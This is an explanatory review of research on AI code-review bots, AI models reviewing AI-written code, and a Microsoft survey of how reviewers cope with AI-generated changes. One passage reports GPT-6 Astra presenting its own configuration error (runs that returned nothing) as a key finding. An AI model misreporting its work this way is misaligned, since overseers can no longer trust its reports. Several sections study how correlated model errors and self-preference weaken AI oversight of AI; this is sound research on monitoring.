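The filter would also remove about half of the useful comments, though. Suppose developers would reject 56 of 100 comments and accept or discuss the other 44. The filter would remove 49 of the 56, but also 23 of the 44. A project with more comments than it can handle might accept that loss, but one that uses the bot to catch serious bugs probably shouldn't.

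### Why merge rates don't settle the question

Companies that sell review bots sometimes suggest that people have little left to do. Qodo, one such company, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares such claims with data from 3,109 pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub. Its main comparison uses the 2,456 on which reviewers commented without formally approving the change or asking for more work.

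| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

Projects merged between 61% and 68% of pull requests when both bots and people commented. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that bots can't effectively replace human reviewers, which may be true, but these merge rates are weak evidence for it. Maintainers choose which pull requests to read, and they may never comment on one they don't want. A bot will comment on it anyway, so the pull request is counted in the "only bots" group. It would have failed to merge even without the bot.

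The merge rate doesn't contradict Qodo's figure either, since that figure measures how often people comment. To isolate a bot's effect, researchers would need something like random assignment, with the bot switched on for some pull requests and off for similar ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the bots' feedback was worth reading. They took the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging and searched the comments for words associated with important problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. The signal ratio, the share of comments that raised such a problem, was 30% or lower in 60% of these pull requests.

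The average was 20% for Copilot, 28% for GitHub's security bot and 43% for Cursor, though Cursor's figure comes from only five pull requests. Twelve of the 13 bots averaged below 60%, and the other had reviewed only one pull request.

A keyword count is a crude way to find useful comments. "This loop runs one time too many" describes a real bug without mentioning a crash. The bigger problem is that the researchers measured the ratio only in failed pull requests. They say noisy feedback contributes substantially to abandonment, but without the ratio for merged pull requests, we can't tell whether the failed ones had noisier comments.

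*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) included both outcomes. The study used GPT-5.1 to grade 7,416 comments by 29 bots on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. On a scale from 1 to 10, the comments averaged 8.7 for conciseness but only 6.9 for relevance to the code. More than half fell outside the usual categories of review comment, and many of these were about configuration.

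Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. A large, complicated change would both attract more comments and take longer to merge, so this doesn't show that comments cause delays. The lower relevance is consistent with bots continuing to comment after they have made their important points.

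The quality of the comments had almost no relationship with whether pull requests were merged. If anything, projects were slightly less likely to merge pull requests whose comments were more relevant. One possible reason is that a relevant comment may identify a serious flaw. A reviewer who persuades a project to reject a broken change has done a good job, but the review counts as a failure when success is measured by merge rate.

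### Public projects and company code

OpenAI's 52.7% adoption rate is about three times the 16.6% on public projects, but OpenAI counted a comment as adopted if the author changed the code afterward. Zhong and colleagues required a change to the same line that resembled the suggestion and survived the merge. Volunteers can also lose interest and abandon a pull request, in which case every suggestion on it counts as unadopted, while employees usually have to finish the work.

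Codex also concentrates on serious problems and has OpenAI's own review rules to follow, whereas many of the bots in the public record comment freely on style and documentation, often without being told the project's conventions. OpenAI's engineers also have colleagues who can improve the tool when it annoys them.

Whether the code is public may matter less than these other differences. Olewicki and colleagues found almost identical acceptance rates at Mozilla, which develops its software in the open, and at Ubisoft, which doesn't.

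Codex's 52.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI's engineers act on comments from one another. If that rate is close to the 56.5% for human comments on public projects, Codex may be nearly as persuasive as a colleague. If it is 90%, Codex would be much less persuasive.

### Tests that check the comments

Benchmarks can test whether a comment is right instead of whether somebody followed it, but many have weaknesses that favour the bots. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes one test in which each pull request contains a single known bug and false alarms don't affect the score, so a bot that flagged every line could do very well. An expanded version by the software company Augment does measure precision, but Augment's own product came first. These flaws are real, though Qodo has a reason to point them out because it sells a competing reviewer.

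*CR-Bench* (2026) was designed for settings where false alarms are harmful. Its preliminary tests of two types of reviewing agent, each with two advanced models, showed that such agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding. This gives some support to the complaints on GitHub, and the result doesn't depend on whether a busy author responded.

A benchmark also needs a list of the real problems in each pull request, and many take this list from the comments human reviewers made at the time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark AACR-Bench, point out that these comments are noisy and incomplete. If a bot finds a bug that every human reviewer missed, a benchmark based on human comments may count the finding as a false alarm.

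*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns problems that human reviewers raised into automated tests, which avoids comparing the wording of comments. An AI reviewer reads the original pull request, a coding agent revises the code based on the review, and the test then runs on the result. If the test passes, the review was good enough to get the problem fixed.

Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent together passed about 40% of the tests, so a team that ran all four in early 2026 would have missed most of the problems that people had raised in this sample.

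The test is strict, so it somewhat understates the reviewers' ability. In one pull request, a database field was limited to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted to remove the limit. Claude Code flagged that 200 might be too short but suggested 400, the limit on a similar field, so the revised code failed. Its comment would still have shown a developer where the problem was.

The benchmark also gives the AI reviewers no credit for finding real problems that the human reviewers missed, and they often commented on different aspects of the code than the humans did. That is encouraging for a team that uses both, because a bot adds most when it finds things people don't. But the human reviewers still have to read the code themselves to find the other 60%, so the bot improves coverage without saving them much time.

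## When AI reviews code that AI wrote

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one missed. Suppose a program contains 100 bugs, of which an AI reviewer would catch 60 and a person 50. If their misses are independent, the person catches half of the 40 bugs that the AI misses, and together they catch 80. But if the person misses 80% of what the AI misses, they catch only eight of those 40, and the total is 68. In general,

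$$\text{share caught together} = 1 - m \times n$$

where *m* is the share of bugs the AI misses and *n* is the share of those that the person also misses. That gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% for independent misses and 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% for overlapping ones.

The person catches 50 bugs either way. But when the misses overlap, the AI has already reported 42 of those 50, so the person's review finds 8 new bugs instead of 20.

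The same arithmetic applies when a person reads less carefully after a clean AI review. Someone who would have found 20 of the 40 missed bugs may skim the code the AI didn't comment on and find only eight, which brings the total down to 68 again. A company can deal with overlapping blind spots by choosing a different reviewer, but if its reviewers are skimming, it might do better to hide the AI's comments until they have finished reading, as Tufano and colleagues recommended.

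The bugs left in AI-written code are mostly ones the model failed to notice while writing it. A reviewer that runs on the same model may miss them too.

### How many AI-written changes no person reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened on fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and 16% had at least one human reviewer. Among the reviewed pull requests, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers.

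So 84% had no visible human review. The true share that nobody read is probably lower, because a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without commenting leaves no review for the researchers to count. But the researchers also counted someone who only told an agent to fix a failed test as having taken part.

Human-written code often gets no visible human review either. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in each group, reviewed or not.

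| | Written by AI | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Only AI reviewed it | 41% | 35% |
| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |
| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

People took part about equally often, but they wrote far fewer review comments on the AI's code. About a quarter of those comments were instructions to an agent, which the last row excludes. That row still includes remarks such as "thanks", so it only roughly measures how closely anyone examined the code.

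Companies seem to keep people more involved. In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written, yet 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, the AI review company that sponsored the survey, benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work.

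The manual reviews may not be very deep. Most respondents (58%) said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Checking those flags removes false alarms, but it can't find any of the 40 bugs the AI missed in the example.

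### What comment counts can't show

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 2.83 million pull requests with a recognisable trace of a coding agent, such as a standard signature in the description. At least one AI tool had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 84% of those, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and in most of these cases that product was GitHub's Copilot. If AI reviewers were more lenient with code from their own product, we might expect them to comment on it less.

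The 8.8% is much lower than the 35% of pull requests that AI agents reviewed in Duma and colleagues' sample, probably because that sample came only from popular projects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also counted only the tools they could identify.

Four products had reviewed enough of both their own and other products' code for a comparison:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own product's code | Comments per pull request, other products' code | Effect size |
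| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 | 0.27 |

The effect size is 0 if neither group tends to have more comments, and 1 if every pull request in one group has more comments than every pull request in the other. All four values are small. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q averaged about 60% more comments on their own products' code, but mainly because a minority of those pull requests received very many.

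The tools did comment on code written by their own products. But a missed bug produces no comment, so we can't use these counts to determine whether the author and the reviewer shared a blind spot. Suppose Copilot reports two of the six bugs in a change it wrote and two of the three bugs in a change Codex wrote. The comment counts are the same, but Copilot missed four bugs in its own change and only one in Codex's. The changes actually reviewed may also have differed in size or difficulty, and some of the comments were probably false alarms.

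A review by a different product isn't necessarily a review by a different model, because one product can run several models and two competing products may use the same one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say that testing for shared failures would require known models and known bugs. OpenAI came closer to such a test when it found that its Codex reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

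### Different models make similar mistakes

Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

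A model that grades another model's work tends to approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. If both models have learned that a date library numbers January as 1, when it actually uses 0, one will write the bug and the other may approve it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity while allowing for the fact that two accurate models will agree often anyway. The basic formula is

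$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

In the example with 100 bugs, the person and the AI agree on a bug if both catch it or both miss it. With independent misses, they agree on 50 bugs (both catch 30 and both miss 20), so *κ* is 0. With overlapping misses, they agree on 74 (both catch 42 and both miss 32), so *κ* is (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. The full version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

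Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

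This is a real concern for AI review, but multiple-choice questions are very different from code. A code reviewer can run a program and see that the date is wrong, regardless of what it has learned about the library. The models in both studies are also old, and neither study shows what happens when a reviewer can run tests.

Later results in other fields are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is some reason to expect a second person to add more variety than a second model, although the figures don't measure how much people's mistakes overlap with a model's.

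Having several models vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often discarded it. When several AI agents vote on suspected bugs, as they do on the Claude Code team, the vote could likewise discard a subtle bug that only one agent noticed. Keeping every agent's findings would avoid this, but people would have more false alarms to read.

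Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model helps in reviewing software material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and then planted 150 errors in them. Two separate reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7%.

The gain came partly from GPT-5.4 being good at this task. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the mixed pair, Claude caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85, fewer than the 96 or so expected if their misses had been independent.

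The numbers are less certain than they look because a program matched findings to errors automatically, and Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. More importantly, Claude planted the errors on purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model overlooks bugs it introduces by accident.

### Models judging their own work

Models also tend to favour their own output, which could make them lenient reviewers of their own code. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased.

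Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the better one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research that found the preference mostly legitimate but harmful when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra failed to recognise its own mistake. The model ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that also assumed the limit was high enough would probably have approved the report.

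Still, choosing between two pieces of work is different from looking for bugs in one. A model might rank its own program above a better one but find an error in it when asked to look for one. Evidence of self-preference is therefore a weaker argument against same-model review than evidence of missed bugs would be.

### Checking can be easier than writing

The best argument for same-model review is that a model can often find a mistake it has just made. A model writing a program has to choose an approach, get every detail right and keep track of all the requirements, whereas the same model reviewing it starts with a finished program and can concentrate on one doubtful line at a time. People also regularly find mistakes when they reread their own writing.

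Whether a model catches its own bug also depends on why it made the mistake. Suppose a model forgets to handle an empty list in one program out of five. If a fresh review misses the problem one time in five, independently of the original mistake, the bug survives in only one program out of 25. But if the model has learned the wrong rule about a library, it may repeat the mistake in every review.

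CriticGPT is early evidence that a model can usefully review code written by a closely related model. It shared a base model with ChatGPT, although it had extra training in reviewing code.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested models without such training. Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-competition problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could read the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked.

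| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex fixed nearly two thirds of its own failed attempts by rereading them. Seeing the drafts seems to have helped. Random variation probably can't explain the result, because a completely new attempt should pass about as often as Codex's first attempts did. Claude fixed a few more of Codex's failures than Codex did, but most of the gain didn't require a second model.

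Claude's review of its own code did not improve the code overall. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its work while writing, since it took more than twice as long as Codex on each problem. If so, part of what we call review is extra thinking that the writer could have done earlier. Claude also got only ten programs wrong, too few to show much about its ability to correct itself.

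Codex made Claude's code worse, which shows that a different model isn't automatically a better reviewer. In one case it replaced a working solution with one that failed. On a real pull request, the author could reject such a change, but only after spending time working out that it was wrong. The reviewers might have done less damage if Xiang and colleagues had asked them to decide whether the draft needed changes before they rewrote it.

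The experiment shows that a model can catch many of its own mistakes. But the problems were self-contained and had complete instructions, so we can't infer how well same-model review works in a large code base. Goel and colleagues accept that AI oversight is promising where checking is easier than writing, but suggest that the advantage may be larger when the writing and reviewing models differ more.

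A reviewer that can run code can also test the writer's first impression of it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the incorrect output it produced.

But in 163 reviews, the models raised a specific concern about how the code worked and still approved the patch, compared with 106 in which they raised no concern. Some of those concerns may not have been about the real defect. Even so, a company that looks only at whether the AI approved a change could miss a useful warning in the review text.

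Same-model review is least promising for bugs that depend on knowledge missing from the code. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code written by a model from its own family. It caught all five ordinary bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that required business knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct.

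Four models from three families had the same wide range of results on bugs of this kind. A second model can't be expected to know which interpolation method a bank has agreed to use if nobody has written it down. Someone who works there may know, and can catch the bug in review or add the rule to the AI reviewer's instructions.

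## How reviewers at Microsoft work with AI review

Reviewers need enough time and attention to catch bugs that depend on unwritten knowledge. In a study published in November 2026, Newman and colleagues asked developers how AI had affected both. They don't name the developers' company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research there as an intern.

The researchers first interviewed 24 developers. They recruited 17 from two very large repositories, starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests, and chose most of the other seven because those developers seemed to use AI for review. In July and August 2026, the researchers emailed a survey to 28,130 people picked at random from those who had recently commented on code. They used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished the survey.

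With so few responses, the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole company. The busiest reviewers may have skipped the survey because it took 10 to 15 minutes, or they may have been more likely to answer it because they wanted to complain. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools and encourages its developers to experiment with them, so opinions elsewhere may be less favourable.

### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

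Most respondents thought AI had improved their reviewing, but most also had trouble keeping up with the volume.

| Question | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How has AI affected the quality of your review? | 78% better | 4% worse |
| How has AI affected its speed? | 68% faster | 11% slower |
| Was it difficult to keep up over the past six weeks? | 18% disagreed | 62% agreed |
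| How does keeping up compare with the time before authors used AI? | 22% easier | 56% harder |

Newman and colleagues found that respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't (a weak correlation, r = 0.16). They also measured how often respondents used AI for review, whether they had seen AI-written comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, although we might expect such an association if AI made reviewing faster.

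One likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. A software architect in the study reported building a review agent because reviews could otherwise have taken eight hours a day. Suppose one reviewer gets 30 pull requests a week, a colleague gets 15, and each request takes 20 minutes. If the busier reviewer adopts a tool that cuts this to 15 minutes, their weekly review time falls from 10 hours to 7.5. The colleague, without the tool, spends five. A survey would show the AI user having more trouble keeping up, even though the tool saves 2.5 hours a week.

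The volume of code may also have grown enough to outweigh the time AI saves. If AI cuts review time per change by 20% while the number of changes grows by 50%, total review time still rises by 20%. This could explain why most people find it harder to keep up than before, but it can't explain why AI users do no better than their colleagues, unless the users' workloads grew more.

AI review may bring maintainers more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub Copilot's reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, while those from bots merged more slowly.

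Most of the increase in human submissions came from a spike in the first month, and human submissions later fell below those in the comparison group. Bot submissions kept rising, though most of these bots were simple programs that open routine pull requests, not AI agents. Maintainers who expected more work may have been more likely to adopt the AI reviewer, so the reviewer may not have caused the whole increase.

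*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Review work grew to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Finally, respondents may misjudge their speed. A reviewer easily notices the time saved when AI drafts a comment, but may not add up the minutes spent checking AI findings. In the survey, 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. When Tufano and colleagues timed developers, reviews by GPT-4 saved them no time. Reviews can also get faster because people read less of the code, but faster reviews raise review capacity only if people still examine each change properly.

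Newman and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They split respondents between two sets of questions, one about the difficulties of review and one about using AI, so no respondent reported both whether AI had made them faster and whether they could keep up. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare answers with records of how long each person's reviews took.

The comparison between users and non-users is also weak because nearly everyone (93%) had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and only 1% had no experience of AI review at all. If the bots save everybody some time, comparing people who do and don't use additional AI tools won't reveal it. A better test would be to give those tools to randomly chosen reviewers and record their hours, the number of changes they reviewed and the bugs they missed.

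### What reviewers do with the tools

The most common use of AI was to understand a pull request and guide the review, which 79% of respondents to that question had done. Interviewees asked for summaries or line-by-line explanations, especially when a change was large or in an unfamiliar part of the code. OpenAI's CriticGPT instead gave reviewers a list of bugs. Understanding the code takes up much of a review, so help with it could save more time than a list of bugs, but a wrong explanation could mislead the reviewer about the entire change.

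Many reviewers had AI write comments but kept some control over them. In the survey, 46% chose which of its comments to post and 39% edited them first, while 23% let AI post comments automatically. When other people's tools had commented on a pull request, 89% of respondents checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 4% mostly ignored them. This checking makes over-reliance on individual comments less of a worry, but it takes time.

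Fewer people used AI to decide what to read. A quarter used it to prioritise parts of a change, and 13% to prioritise whole pull requests. These uses could save a lot of time if the AI chose well.

So far, it seems difficult for a tool to pick out the few parts of a diff that most need a person's attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a tool at Meta designed to do this. In a test on 208 diffs in which human reviewers had identified a problem, at least one of Spotlight's top five suggestions pointed to the right place in only about 10% of the diffs, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A person who read only the parts Spotlight highlighted would have missed most of the known problems.

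### Larger changes and authors who can't explain them

Respondents who worked as developers before AI-assisted coding also compared their current problems with their earlier ones. The first column of numbers shows the share who encountered each problem at least half the time.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
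| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked correct but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

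Descriptions of code changes had improved, but authors were less able to answer questions about their code. This makes sense if AI writes both the code and the description. A reviewer gets a clear account of what changed but may find that nobody knows why. One interviewee described authors replying that AI had written something and they had left it in.

When an author doesn't know why an odd line is there, the reviewer has to spend time working out its purpose from the code. Interviewees also described authors who passed review comments to an agent and returned with a revision that still didn't work, so the reviewer was in effect directing the agent through the author.

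Developers elsewhere describe a similar problem. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents generally didn't reject code just because AI had written it. They were more willing to review it if the author explained the reasons for a change, had tested it beyond the automated checks, answered questions and would take responsibility for the code after merging. When the author doesn't do these things, reviewers have to do some of the work themselves.

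Subtle errors also take a long time to find. An interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. A reviewer could have confirmed that the fix worked and still missed this side effect, because spotting it required knowing how people used the product.

The interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who didn't address their comments, while survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they picked interviewees with heavy review loads. These problems may therefore mainly affect a minority of reviewers, and a company that looks only at the average could miss them.

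### Fatigue and less careful reading

Among respondents, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said they had been asked to stay fully in control but "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough at a pull request. Newman and colleagues report helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

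This worry is compatible with 78% saying that AI had improved their review. In the earlier example of a program with 100 bugs, the AI and a person who skimmed after its review together caught 68, more than the 50 the person would find alone but fewer than the 80 possible with careful reading. Reviewers may notice the gain because they see the bugs the AI finds, but they don't see the other 12 they would have caught by reading more carefully.

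Records from GitHub also suggest that reviewers become less demanding over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

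Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. But the agents may have improved during those seven months, and better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if people read it as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in a control group of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

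The result also bears on the Microsoft survey, which had no control group. Newman and colleagues asked people to compare review now with review before authors used AI to write code. Tighter deadlines or staff cuts over the same years could have made reviewers more tired and hurried, and respondents may have blamed AI for some of that.

Awan's comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that AI tools in general make reviewers less careful. Developers in the control projects, which have no agents, may still use a chatbot to write code or summarise a change before approving it. If AI tools were making reviewers less careful everywhere, reviews would get worse in those projects too, and the comparison could miss the effect. The study is better evidence that having agents contribute to a project doesn't make its reviewers less careful.

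Awan found that agents had one large effect, increasing the length of pull request descriptions by 76.8%. This fits the Microsoft respondents' view that missing context had become less common. Testing also improved slightly, and Awan found no sign that developers put less effort into their own code.

Other GitHub data point towards more human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. They warn that such trends depend on how researchers count. For example, whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

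More people may therefore be looking at agents' code while each looks less carefully. GitHub records who approved or commented on a change, but not how closely anyone read it.

### From checking lines to judging design

At Microsoft, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees gave two different reasons for the shift. Some trusted AI to deal with small errors, so they could focus on whether a change fitted the product. Others had so many large changes to review that they could no longer read every line, so they concentrated on the questions that seemed most important.

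Reviewers also have more design questions to answer. In the survey, 44% said authors discussed design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. When an agent can build a working version quickly, an author may skip the discussion and submit the finished code. The reviewer then has to judge the design and the code together, and rejecting the design means discarding the code. Most respondents (56%) also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

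This shift makes sense if AI reliably catches the errors that people no longer look for. Maddila and colleagues found that human reviewers at Meta still concentrated on those errors. The researchers sorted 2,000 human comments that had led to code changes and compared them with 2,000 comments from Meta's AI reviewer.

| Subject of comment | People | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% |
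| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% |

The AI reviewer made design comments more than four times as often as people did, and security comments about a tenth as often. This is nearly the opposite of how the Microsoft interviewees hoped to divide the work. If Meta's human reviewers had stopped looking for bugs and security problems, this AI reviewer might not have found them.

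The figures don't contradict the Microsoft respondents, who described how their attention had changed, not what share of it went to design. Meta's sample of human comments also leaves out those that didn't lead to a code change. It could therefore miss comments asking whether a feature should exist, since these may start a long discussion or lead the author to drop the change.

Focusing more on design may weaken other benefits of review. In the Microsoft survey, 62% said interactions with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 50% found review less valuable for learning new approaches to coding. One interviewee felt like a "pass through" to the authors' language models. A junior developer who hands every comment to an agent may fix the code without learning why it was wrong.

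### What reviewers think would help

The strategies reviewers found most helpful mostly reduced the work that reached them. Among strategies for using AI, they ranked having authors run an AI review before asking a person to look as the most helpful. In the survey, 69% had used this or seen it used. Running several AI passes or agents on the same pull request ranked second.

Respondents also chose the two most helpful strategies from a separate list that didn't focus on AI tools:

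| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect authors to review their own changes first | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require changes to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
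| Block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

Widely used strategies have an advantage in this ranking because more people have seen them. Only 12% had seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but nearly as many chose them, so these sessions may be more useful than their low rank suggests. Newman and colleagues also point out that they measured what people found helpful, not whether the strategies improved review.

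Asking authors to check their work first seems particularly sensible. An author who reads the AI's comments and fixes the real problems saves the reviewer from sorting through them, and may understand the change better. It also shifts some of the work created by AI-written code back to the person who submitted it. But an author who doesn't understand the code may accept bad suggestions, and even a good author can overlook things a colleague would question.

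Meta has let some authors go further and merge changes after their own AI-assisted check, without waiting for a colleague's review. Maddila and colleagues report that Meta attributed no defects to these changes but reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard diffs. Both rates are low and the groups weren't randomly chosen, but the higher rate is a reason to be cautious about replacing a colleague's review with an author's own check.

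Over half of reviewers (57%) had also become more selective about what they examined within a pull request, and 34% had set aside more time for review. They rated the two approaches about equally helpful, but only being more selective could let them review more changes in the same number of hours.

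## Whether review keeps up with code volume across firms

Reviewers can get through more changes in a week if a tool makes each review quicker or if they leave some changes unread. A simple formula combines the two. Suppose a group of reviewers has *H* hours a week, and a change takes *t* hours to review without AI. AI saves a share *g* of that time but adds *v* hours per change for checking spurious findings. Nobody reads a share *s* of the changes. The number of changes the group can handle in a week is then

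$$\text{capacity} = \frac{H}{(1 - s) \times \left(t(1 - g) + v\right)}$$

A reviewer who has 10 hours a week and needs 30 minutes per change can review 20 changes a week. If AI saves 30% of that time and raises no false alarms, each change takes 21 minutes and the reviewer can handle about 28.

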